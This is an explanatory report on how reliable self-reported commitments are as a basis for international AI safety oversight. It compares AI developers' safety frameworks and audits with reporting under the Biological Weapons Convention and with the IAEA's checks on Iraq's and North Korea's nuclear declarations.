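# How reliable are self-reported commitments as a basis for international AI safety oversight?

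## How self-reporting works and how it fails

In self-reporting, a state or company describes its own activities to whoever oversees it. Arms control treaties, climate agreements and the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) all depend on it. A government declares how many missiles it holds or how much carbon dioxide its economy emits, and an AI company describes how it tested a new model and what safeguards it added. The readers of such a self-report, or declaration, usually know much less about the subject than its author does.

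In late 2026, governments know the safety practices of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) mostly from the developers' own accounts, such as safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do at given risk levels. A system card is published with a particular model and describes that model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments use only public information and products. Such information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

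Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. A US order of June 2026 created a 30-day window for early government access to new models, but according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), it is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Companies have made a series of pledges since 2023, and in the latest, six companies promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The pledges remain voluntary, part of what Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls a self-regulatory framework.

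California's 2025 law tries to combine reliance on the companies with some checking. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies gain powers to verify their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out this approach to frontier AI, borrowing the Cold War arms control slogan "trust but verify". The report does not treat disclosure as enough. In a passage that ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes, it recalls that tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

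### Promise, report, review, verification

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. This promise is a commitment, and nobody can check it when it is made because it concerns future conduct. Some months later, the company publishes a self-report in the form of a system card, stating that it ran the tests and that the results fell below its danger threshold. Outside specialists may then conduct an expert review, in which they read the card against agreed rules and ask why the company left out one class of test. These reviewers usually measure nothing themselves. Verification begins when someone checks the card against evidence that the company does not control, for instance by putting their own questions to the model and scoring the answers.

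Official definitions of verification are often looser than this. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines it as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement, and classes a state's own declaration as a "passive" form of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes any process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. Under definitions this broad, members of a treaty that required only self-reports could still claim that it included some verification. Climate practice leans towards the stricter sense. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in a definition that the GHG Institute reproduces, says that verifying a national emissions inventory typically involves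 methods external to it, such as comparison with gas concentrations in the atmosphere.

Such atmospheric data are an independent measurement because others can gather them without the reporter's help. A third-party audit, in which an outside firm or institute examines a company's records and practices, is harder to classify. It can amount to verification, but its strength depends on which records the company provides and whether the auditor can check them against other evidence.

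Treating these steps as one causes confusion, because a commitment can change between the promise and the report. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered an outside review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes an earlier case, in which Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then formally dropped the promise in 2025. A company that loosens a promise before reporting on it can truthfully say it kept the promise as now worded, and a reviewer who checks the report only against that wording will find nothing wrong.

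### Gaps, mistakes and lies

A report can be inaccurate, meaning that it includes something false, or incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something it should include. Nuclear inspectors make the same distinction but call accuracy "correctness". According to training slides from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), checking correctness shows that a state has not diverted the nuclear material it declared, and checking completeness gives grounds for believing that it has no undeclared material.

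Completeness is much harder to check than accuracy. An inspector can check accuracy by visiting a declared store and counting the drums, but to find an undeclared store, the inspector has to search the country or look for traces of it in other data. Nuclear inspectors focused mainly on declared sites until undeclared material turned up at undeclared locations in some states. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency started a programme in 1993 to strengthen its ability to check completeness as well as accuracy, which led in 1997 to a model agreement giving inspectors additional legal authority.

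The same distinction applies to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into confirming that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared computing clusters or uses. On a smaller scale, a developer can accurately describe every test it includes in a system card but leave out one that went badly. It can also run a dangerous model only inside the company, where no outsider would know to ask about it.

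The cause of a reporting failure matters as much as its type because it determines the remedy. Some reports are missing or incomplete simply because nobody in the ministry knew about the duty to report, or because the form did not make clear what to include. Precise instructions and a deadline help, as does having someone check for missing reports. Comparing the reports with another list, such as customs records, can expose the remaining gaps.

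Other reports are wrong because those reporting made mistakes or lacked the means to report accurately. In the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a panel of government experts observed that states may misinterpret their obligations or not be fully aware of them. As an example of weak capacity, the panel cited states that were willing but unable to carry out Security Council resolution 1540, which requires every state to have controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For such cases, the panel recommended advice, encouragement and help in building capacity.

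None of that works on strategic misreporting, which is leaving out or falsifying information on purpose, because the author already knows the truth. The prospect that someone will find contrary evidence and act on it does change the author's behaviour. For deliberate violations that threaten other states, the panel contemplated measures up to action by the Security Council.

Applying the wrong remedy can do harm. If overseers punish honest mistakes, reporters learn to disclose as little as possible. If they send trainers to a government that is lying, they may help it lie more convincingly. An outsider often cannot tell whether a wrong figure is a mistake or a lie, and AI auditing has not solved this problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors at the lower levels rely more on what the company tells them, and only at the top level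 could they rule out significant deception. In January 2026 the best existing practice reached the lowest level, and the two highest were not yet feasible. A competent audit could therefore catch errors and gaps but miss a careful lie.

### How much a clean report should change anyone's mind

A small calculation shows how little an unchecked report can tell its reader. Take 1,000 parties to an agreement and suppose that 20% of them cheat. The 800 honest parties always file a clean report, meaning one that shows no violation. The 200 cheats do so 95% of the time, which makes 190 false clean reports. The reader now has 990 clean reports, of which 190 come from cheats:

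P(cheat | clean report) = (0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.19

Before reading anything, the reader put the chance of cheating at 20%. After a clean report it is about 19%. The report barely helps because cheats and honest parties file nearly the same thing. (The ten cheats who admit a violation are another matter. In this example an admission settles the question, and in practice too a statement against the author's own interest deserves more belief than a flattering one.)

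A review that catches half of the 190 false reports and never accuses an honest party would leave 895 clean reports, 95 of them false. The chance that a party with a clean report is cheating would then fall to about 11%. Lowering that chance to 5% would require catching about 78% of false reports, and lowering it to 1% would require catching about 96%. No review can lower it to zero. The IAEA, which has far stronger powers than any AI overseer, says that absolute assurance is not possible and that it aims for credible assurance.

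Readers of a report also need to know how good its review is, because a weak review with a strong reputation can leave them worse informed than no review at all. If a review catches half of false reports but everyone believes it catches 90%, they will put the chance of cheating after a report passes at about 2%, when it is actually 11%. UNIDIR warned of a related danger, that a violator may use a verification system to claim a "clean bill of health".

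### When a false report pays

The second calculation concerns the reporter's choice. Let G be what a party gains from a false report, p the chance that someone detects it, and L the loss that follows detection. Lying pays when

G > p × L

With a gain of 100 from lying and a loss of 500 if caught, honesty is the better choice only if the chance of detection exceeds 20%. This assumes that the liar keeps the gain even when caught. If the overseers can take it back as well, the threshold drops to about 17%. A smaller loss raises the threshold, to 40% for a loss of 250. If the loss is below 100, lying is profitable even when detection is certain.

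Deterrence therefore doesn't require perfect detection, as UNIDIR also argued, and several weak sources of information can together deter as well as a strong one. In this example, two independent checks that each catch 12% of false reports would fail to deter on their own, but together they catch about 23%. The review in the earlier calculation caught half. That left an 11% chance that a clean report was false, but it is far more than enough to deter a party that faces these gains and losses. Where cheats respond to incentives, a review may do more good by discouraging false reports than by finding them, but it won't deter a party that doesn't care about getting caught.

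Wildeford writes that companies can withdraw from voluntary AI commitments whenever they like and face minimal immediate repercussions. But a company that can openly drop a promise with few repercussions has less need to pretend it kept it, so companies may be more likely to weaken their promises and report truthfully than to report falsely.

Among other things, the model leaves out damage to reputation and false accusations. If a party is caught in one lie, others may stop believing its other statements. That loss can be much larger than any formal penalty, and the liar will not know its size in advance. If the review in the first example also wrongly flagged 10% of honest reports, it would accuse 80 honest parties along with 95 cheats, so almost half of the accused would be innocent. This makes heavy penalties less attractive, and an overseer would want to let the accused explain before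 anyone imposes them.

The model also covers only a report's effect on outsiders, but preparing a report can change the organization that writes it. A ministry that must declare its stocks has to count them, and a company that must publish a danger threshold has to get its managers to agree on one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer expecting independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. Some of these benefits would occur even if readers learned very little from the report.

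### Why anyone reports, and how companies differ from states

States report because treaties oblige them to, but also because they want other members' information and have to offer their own in return. A compliant state can use its declarations to calm suspicion, while one that stays away or takes part reluctantly arouses it, as the United Nations panel noted. Membership may also bring practical benefits. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists technical support for peaceful nuclear energy and chemistry among the inducements to join the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes.

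Companies have different motives. Wildeford lists public standing, the wish to avoid harsher government action, and the chance to show which practices work before legislators write them into law. A widely adopted voluntary practice can also become the legal standard for everyone, because courts often look at what a company's competitors do when deciding whether it was negligent. Customers, investors and insurers want assurance as well. All of these motives encourage companies to publish reassuring reports, but they encourage accurate ones only if outsiders check them.

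Competition gives AI companies a reason to cut corners on safety. Wildeford describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company gains by doing so whatever its rivals do, although all would be better off if none did. Brundage and colleagues see the same conflict between commercial interest and safety inside companies, where the people judging whether a model is safe may come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. States have conflicts of interest too, but a product launch rarely depends on a ministry's emissions inventory.

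States under arms treaties and AI developers both have secrets to protect. Inspectors at a military base may see weapons the treaty does not cover, and inspectors at a chemical plant may see commercial processes. AI developers have trade secrets, and they also have a safety reason to withhold information, because a detailed account of how a safeguard works may help someone defeat it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an omission is justified or merely convenient for the reporter.

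Company reports also go out of date faster. Missile numbers and annual emissions change slowly enough for a yearly declaration to make sense, but an AI developer may change a model, or the software around it, at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The developer also may not fully understand its own system's risks, so even a sincere system card can be wrong about them. When outsiders get access to confidential information, the developer can still substantially influence the timing and scope of their assessment and whether the results are published.

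A company should in one respect be easier to check than a state, because the government it operates under can demand its documents, question its staff and fine it for false statements. A state can refuse inspectors, and other governments may have no remedy short of sanctions or force. Scher and Thiergart note that methods designed for agreements between countries could also serve domestic regulation of companies, and that physical inspection of data centres can often be used in place of technical tools that do not yet exist. But a foreign government that wants to know what a company is doing still has to rely on the company's word, the home government's account or evidence of its own.

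## Biological weapons: yearly declarations without review

Of the treaties on weapons of mass destruction, the Biological Weapons Convention relies most heavily on self-reporting by its members. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, took effect in 1975 and had 190 member states by the end of 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. An international organization oversees the ban on chemical weapons, but the biological treaty has no inspectors and only a four-person support unit. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025) describes its role in a background paper for a United Nations conference. Since 1987, members have exchanged yearly forms, called confidence-building measures, about their laboratories, disease outbreaks and other relevant activities.

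Governments tried to add verification, but negotiations on a protocol failed in 2001, when the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft (Dando and Whitby, 2025). He said the traditional approach to arms control "is not a workable structure for biological weapons". Biology poses a special problem because any country with a large pharmaceutical industry already has much of the equipment and expertise that a weapons programme would need. The failure left the yearly declarations as the treaty's only formal tool for transparency.

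### What the forms cover and who can read them

At a review conference in 1986, the members agreed on the exchange to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts drew up the first forms the following year, and the members added several topics at a conference in 1991. In 2011 they dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, and they have not changed the forms since.

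| Form | What the state describes | Since |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories | 1987 |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes | 1991 |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | 1987 |
| C | Publication of research results | 1987 |
| E | Laws and regulations | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
| G | Vaccine production facilities | 1991 |

States can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" on a cover sheet. Reports are due on 15 April and cover the previous calendar year, although *How to submit*, from the BWC Implementation Support Unit, tells states that a late report is much better than none. Every member state can read all the reports on a password-protected site, but everyone else can read only those that the reporting states have chosen to publish.

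Officials originally described the measures as "politically binding". Governments accepted them by consensus at a conference, but the treaty does not mention them and they create no legal duty. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a 2024 Johns Hopkins University study by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, found that members still disagree about what "politically binding" requires. Some of the diplomats and experts interviewed thought reporting had the same standing as other conference decisions, such as the collection of members' financial contributions. Others considered it wholly voluntary, which would make it much like the questionnaire that AI companies answer under the G7's Hiroshima Process.

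The support unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, told delegates in August 2025 that the reports are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification, according to a United Nations (2025) transcript. He was distinguishing the reports, which are still self-reports, from the formal declarations that a verification system would require.

### Who reports

Before 2021, at most half of the members filed a report in any year. In 2023, 104 members did, but only 31 of their reports were public, so outsiders could read reports from about one member in six.

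The number of reports has kept rising. The support unit received 113 in 2024, from about 60% of the membership. It had received 108 by 12 September 2025 and expected to pass the 2024 record. The number of states that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35, nearly a fifth of the members, in August 2025. By then 63 states, about a third, had reported in each of the past six years, and the rest had reported irregularly. Secrecy has changed less. Of the reports that had arrived by August 2025, 65% were open only to other governments.

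These figures measure participation, which is only one part of completeness. A state may file a report that leaves out most of what it should contain, and the members encourage newcomers to start with a partial report. BWPP (2023), a civil society project that follows the treaty's meetings, gives the example of a country that sends only its summary of legislation in the first year and adds other forms later. There is no minimum, so a single form counts as a report. This is a sensible way to help a small ministry get started, but it means the yearly total can rise while the average report contains less.

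Many gaps in the declarations probably have innocent causes. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit polled about 60 of the officials who coordinate their countries' reports. Almost half said they needed guidance or substantial help, and 42% had done the work for only one or two years. The unit has also found that many of these officials have no legal authority to demand information from other ministries or laboratories, so they may leave out a laboratory whose managers don't reply.

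### The Soviet reports and Russia's admission

The best-documented case of strategic misreporting under the convention is the Soviet Union's, which began with the first exchange in 1987. Its successor, Russia, told the working group in August 2025 that it had reported every year since then. But The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* reported in 1992 that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, had admitted that banned activities went on from 1946 until March 1992. The Soviet government therefore filed all its reports while violating the treaty, and none disclosed the weapons programme.

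The early forms made concealment easier. Until 1991 they had no section on biological defence or past offensive work, so a government could list a laboratory and its publications without having to say anything about weapons. A report could contain accurate entries and still be badly incomplete. Better forms would have forced Soviet officials to lie more openly, but it is hard to believe the officials would have told the truth.

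People who had worked inside the programme revealed the truth about it. A presentation by CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, identifies the two most important. Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in October 1989, had directed one of the four main research institutes of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organization that ran much of the programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in the autumn of 1992. He had earlier headed one of the largest Soviet production plants, so he could describe manufacturing as well as research. The United States and Britain had accused Moscow of continuing the programme, and Russian officials had denied it.

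Russia first gave an official account of the programme in 1992, in its return on the new Form F. The return acknowledged past offensive work but did not satisfy the Americans or the British. After talks in Moscow that September, Russia agreed to give "further clarification" of the form and to provide information on request about what it had dismantled, according to the three governments' joint statement, archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Foreign experts were to join an investigation of the St Petersburg institute that Pasechnik had run, and to visit it promptly. The State Department's account of the meeting, *U.S., UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), reports that Russia had ended offensive research and dismantled experimental production lines.

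The State Department has complained in its compliance reports for years that Russia's declarations do not adequately document whether it destroyed the programme's weapons-related items or converted them to peaceful use. A series of visits followed the Moscow talks but broke down before any foreign team had inspected Russia's military biological laboratories. Russia maintains that it has no stockpile and does no illegal work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that Western officials and analysts still have doubts, which are harder to settle because civilian and military biology overlap.

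The forms played almost no part in exposing the programme. They became useful later, after defectors and foreign governments had forced a partial admission, because Form F put Russia's account in writing and gave others specific claims to question. The lack of other equally well-proven cases does not show that the remaining reports are honest, because nobody systematically checks them and a successful lie would leave no trace in the record.

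### What diplomats and experts think of the reports

Between May 2023 and January 2024, Shearer and colleagues held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries. Of these people, 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. The researchers coded the answers by topic to see which concerns recurred. The sample is not representative, because about half of the invitations to delegations went unanswered and most of the states that took part had long histories of reporting. If anything, this bias makes the criticisms more telling, since many came from people whose governments invest in the system.

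Many interviewees worried about false or missing information. Several thought that states share only what they want to and are unlikely to reveal anything incriminating or anything that others could not already find. They suspected certain states of deception. But Shearer and colleagues also heard about ordinary causes of error, such as differing ideas of what counts as biological defence, poor translations of key terms, and ministries with too few staff to check a draft.

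The forms have also become dated. States report on their highest-security laboratories, but scientists can do much worrying research in less secure ones that the forms may miss. Floor space and staff numbers are less informative than they once were, because modern methods need less of both. Anyone can find scientific papers and outbreak news online, often long before the yearly report arrives. A state could therefore fill in the forms completely and accurately without revealing much about whether it could make, or was making, a weapon.

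The interviewees were more positive about the benefits of reporting for the states that do it. Many delegations said that collecting the information helped them understand their own research and biological defence systems, find the right people in other agencies and notice gaps in their laws. Poorer countries also saw the reports as a way to identify possible partners and sources of help. But these benefits go mainly to governments that are trying to comply, so they do little to reassure anyone worried about governments that aren't.

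### Nobody has the job of reading them

The support unit receives, distributes and counts the reports. It has neither the staff nor the mandate to analyse them, and the treaty has no other body to do so. Each government has to read the reports itself, and few appear to do much of this. In the unit's workshop poll, 29% of respondents said they never looked at other countries' reports, 30% hardly ever did, 34% sometimes did and 7% did so regularly. Feakes cautioned that the sample was not necessarily representative, but the respondents' work included preparing reports.

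Language is a further obstacle, because states may file in any of the six official languages of the United Nations. One interviewee recalled an estimate that human translation would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the treaty's annual budget. The website now offers machine translation, but when Shearer and colleagues described the system, it could translate only public reports because it sends the text to outside software.

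Nobody is assigned to compare a state's latest report with last year's, or its list of laboratories with its scientists' publications, so these simple checks are left to chance. When something looks wrong, states have no routine way to ask about it. The treaty obliges members to consult one another about problems, and a few delegations said they had raised questions bilaterally, but the answers do not necessarily reach other states with the same questions. An honest mistake can therefore stay in the record for years and be hard to tell from a lie. Governments with large intelligence services can compare the reports with their own information, while smaller states mostly have to take them on trust.

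The forms add very little risk for a state that wants to cheat. Its risk of exposure comes from defectors and foreign intelligence, and would exist without any reporting. Nothing in the convention's record suggests that readers can learn much more from its reports than from the unchecked clean reports in the earlier example.

The lack of readers also discourages reporting. Interviewees said that governments find it hard to justify the work when they see little use for the results, and each missing report makes the whole collection less useful. Some outsiders have tried to provide the missing review. BWPP's *BioWeapons Monitor 2014* (2014) used the forms as a starting point for reports on biological activities in 19 countries. Such work shows that analysis is possible without a new treaty body, but researchers cannot do it for the large majority of members, whose reports are secret or do not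 exist.

### More reports, but better ones?

Most attempts to improve the declarations have made reporting easier. The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) published its *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) to raise participation and improve the quality of declarations. The support unit opened an electronic filing system in 2018 and replaced it in 2024. From 2022 to August 2025, it held 55 training events, with 1,888 participants from 145 member states. The unit attributes much of the growth in reporting to such outreach and to greater interest from states. This is plausible, since the number of states that have never reported has fallen.

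There is no comparable evidence on quality. The support unit publishes participation figures, which don't measure whether reports have become fuller or more truthful. Its staff have noticed that states still answer some questions in different ways, even on the cover sheet. Training probably reduces misunderstandings, but nobody seems to have compared a sample of reports from before and after. Electronic filing makes reports easier to search but doesn't make them more accurate. Publishing the reports could do more, because outside specialists could then look for errors, but most governments still keep theirs secret. Interviewees suggested that certain states restricted their reports years ago and never revisited the decision, so some governments may not know that theirs are still restricted.

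Asking for more detail might make the reports more informative but could also reduce their number. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), from a service that reports on the treaty's meetings, describes this as an ongoing dilemma. New questions can also cause political trouble. Russia, for example, wants states to report their military biological work in other countries. Several of Shearer and colleagues' interviewees thought the proposal was politically motivated, and one said the information would be interesting in principle but feared it could be used for disinformation.

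Voluntary peer review comes closer to testing whether a declaration is accurate. A government invites experts from other countries to examine how it carries out the treaty, and it may show them a laboratory. France ran a pilot exercise in 2013, and Georgia opened a laboratory in Tbilisi to foreign experts in 2018. Visitors can ask follow-up questions and see whether a declared laboratory matches its description. But the host decides whom to invite and what to show them, so a visit can support the accuracy of a declaration without showing that it is complete. A secret weapons plant, for example, would be left off the tour. There appears to be no published study of whether these visits led to better declarations.

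States disagree about whether to encourage voluntary visits. Supporters see them as a way to try out ideas for future verification, while critics fear they will distract from negotiating a binding system. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) reports that in August 2025 some delegations wanted the treaty's working group to mention such measures in its recommendations and others opposed it.

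The members set up that working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty, and scheduled its meetings for 2023 to 2026. Its 2025 draft included training, partial first reports and a process for reviewing the forms. The most important proposal for quality was to have the support unit compile factual information from the reports. Switzerland said that this should go beyond counting reports and help members see trends and problems. Iran objected to any use of open sources. Without them, the unit could summarize the reports and perhaps notice contradictions between them, but it could not check them against scientific papers, company records or news of an outbreak. This would be a modest form of expert review at best, far short of verification.

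CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that on 21 August 2026 the group provisionally agreed on its whole section about confidence-building. The last dispute was over how to balance changes to the forms against other voluntary measures, and Peru's delegation drafted the compromise. None of the section takes effect unless every member accepts the full report, and the group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Agreement is far from certain, because at their annual meeting in December 2025 the members could not even adopt a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). If the group succeeds, its recommendations go to a review conference in 2027, which will decide what to do with them.

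## Iraq, North Korea and Syria: incomplete declarations under inspection

The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have inspectors, unlike the biological weapons treaty, but three governments still gave those inspectors declarations that left out the most important facts. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme, North Korea understated how much plutonium it had produced, and Syria kept part of a chemical arsenal it had promised to give up.

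### Checking what a state declares

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept checks by the IAEA. These checks, called safeguards, start from a self-report. The state lists its nuclear material, describes the plants that hold it and reports later changes, such as a delivery of fuel. Inspectors compare the reports with the operator's books, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras behind to cover the time between visits. The basic sum is the one a warehouse uses for stocktaking:

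unaccounted material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 45 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104.5 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the half-kilogram difference. That difference is small compared with the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA uses as the rough amount at which it cannot rule out a bomb. Measurement error is a bigger problem at large plants, where an error of 1% on 1,000 kg is 10 kg, which is more than that threshold.

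This method tests only accuracy, because material that a state never declared appears nowhere in the sum.

The standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, gave the agency a duty to see that safeguards covered all material in peaceful nuclear activities, but it confined routine inspections to agreed points inside declared facilities. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries had pressed for these limits to protect commercial secrets. Many governments also assumed that a country seeking a bomb would divert material from its civilian plants, because an entire secret production line seemed too big and expensive to hide. The agency therefore concentrated on countries with a lot of declared material, such as Canada, West Germany and Japan. It could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but before 1991 it had never used this right at an undeclared site. It also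 had no satellite pictures or regular intelligence to help it decide where to ask.

### Iraq: accurate about the fuel

Iraq's declared nuclear work centred on Tuwaitha, a research complex near Baghdad with reactors from the Soviet Union and France. Inspectors visited about twice a year, mainly to check the reactors' highly enriched uranium fuel, which could also be used in a bomb. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they checked the fuel again and found none missing.

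After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered it, in resolution 687, to declare everything related to nuclear weapons, and gave inspectors much wider access than they have under a safeguards agreement. In its first declarations that April, Iraq admitted to no weapons programme. In June, with help from American intelligence, inspectors tracked down equipment that Iraq was moving by truck. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors had already photographed the cargo. It included parts of calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that enrich uranium. Within days, Iraq admitted that it had been working on several enrichment methods. In September, another team found papers on bomb design in Baghdad. When the inspectors refused to give documents back, Iraqi guards held them in a car park for four days.

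The programme had employed thousands of people, some of them at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. Scientists had also secretly irradiated uranium in a safeguarded reactor and extracted a few grams of plutonium. The inspectors could have kept checking the declared fuel for years without discovering the rest of the programme, because the fuel was where Iraq said it was.

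Even Iraq's safeguarded fuel was less secure than it looked. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large archive and admitted that after invading Kuwait it had started a crash effort to extract the uranium from this fuel and make one bomb. When inspectors checked the fuel in November 1990, Iraq was already planning to use it in a weapon. Inspections were about six months apart, so Iraq might have made substantial progress before anyone noticed. Allied bombing in January 1991 stopped the work.

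### North Korea: samples that contradicted the declaration

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In its initial declaration that May, it reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. It said it had done this in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon.

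After Iraq, the IAEA was less willing to take an initial declaration as its starting point. In North Korea, inspectors took samples by wiping surfaces inside the plant where the country had separated plutonium from used fuel. They also sampled the declared plutonium and the liquid waste from the process.

These samples could be dated. Chemical separation removes the element americium from plutonium, but one plutonium isotope, plutonium-241, then slowly decays into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241, the time since separation is roughly

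t ≈ 20.6 × ln(1 + R) years

A ratio of 5% means the plutonium was separated about one year earlier, 10% about two years and 16% about three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, the samples should all have given the same date. Instead, they pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

A second test compared the plutonium with the waste. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same operation should have the same mix. North Korea's did not match. It must have had plutonium that it had not shown the inspectors, and probably waste too.

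The samples proved that the declaration was wrong but could not show how much plutonium was missing. American intelligence analysts thought there might be enough for one or two bombs. The missing waste could have narrowed the range of possible amounts, and American satellite images showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. North Korea had tried to disguise both. Inspectors briefly saw one of the buildings in 1992. Their hosts denied that it had a lower floor, although earlier images showed one under construction. North Korea then said the sites were military and closed to inspectors.

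In February 1993 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of both places. North Korea refused. The agency's board looked at the satellite images and gave North Korea a month to comply, but on 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the treaty. The board referred the case to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but still kept inspectors out of the two sites.

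In the spring of 1994, North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history. An agreement with the United States that October froze the plants but postponed the question of past plutonium production for years. The agreement collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested its first nuclear bomb. The IAEA never established how much plutonium the 1992 declaration had left out. The agency's *Safeguards in 2025* lists staying ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested" as one of its aims.

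Within months of the declaration, inspectors could show that North Korea's account was false, using samples from places it had let them enter. But by the earlier calculation, the loss that followed was too small compared with the value of a bomb. To find out the truth, inspectors needed access to places North Korea wanted to hide, and no other government was prepared to force it to give that access.

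### The Additional Protocol of 1997

In May 1997, the IAEA's board approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state signs it on top of its existing safeguards agreement.

| | Safeguards agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, the manufacture and export of key equipment, and every building on a nuclear site |
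| Where inspectors can go | Routinely, agreed points in declared facilities | Also any place on a nuclear site and other declared locations, usually at 24 hours' notice |
| Where they can take environmental samples | Places they already have access to | Also other locations that the agency specifies |

The wider declarations make it harder for a state to give a consistent account while hiding a programme. At Tuwaitha in Iraq, for example, an honest account of every building would have had to explain what people did in the ones that inspectors never entered. A state can still lie about a building, but inspectors already on the site may ask to see it with as little as two hours' notice. The agency can also compare declarations by different countries. If one country reports exporting specialized enrichment equipment and the buyer reports no enrichment work, the agency can ask about the discrepancy.

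Environmental sampling gives inspectors evidence that a state finds hard to control. They wipe a surface with a cotton cloth, and laboratories search the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, whose isotopes may reveal what someone did there years earlier. Removing every particle from a building is very difficult. However, inspectors have to know which building to sample. Sampling the air or water across a whole region to look for unknown sites would require separate approval from the board.

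The agency also now reaches its judgements by comparing a state's declarations with everything else its analysts know about the country, including inspection results, satellite images, scientific papers, trade data and information from other governments. This is a form of verification, but some of the evidence comes from foreign intelligence services. They may be mistaken or have their own motives, so the agency has to test their information too.

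South Korea is an example of how the protocol can improve a declaration. Its officials had earlier refused a request to visit a laser laboratory, as they were entitled to do without a protocol in force. In August 2004, in connection with its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea disclosed that scientists there had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000. The amount was tiny, but South Korea should have reported it. The prospect of inspectors entering the laboratory probably helped prompt the disclosure, although the new form also required officials to ask their own scientists more questions.

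### What the "broader conclusion" means

For most states, the IAEA can conclude only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. To do so, the agency must find no sign that declared material has been diverted and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

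For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements (41%), including Morocco for the first time. Another 61 had an Additional Protocol, but the agency was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. A further 45 had no protocol in force, so the agency could not draw the broader conclusion for them. By 30 June 2025, the IAEA (2025) counted 138 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, one more than at the end of 2024.

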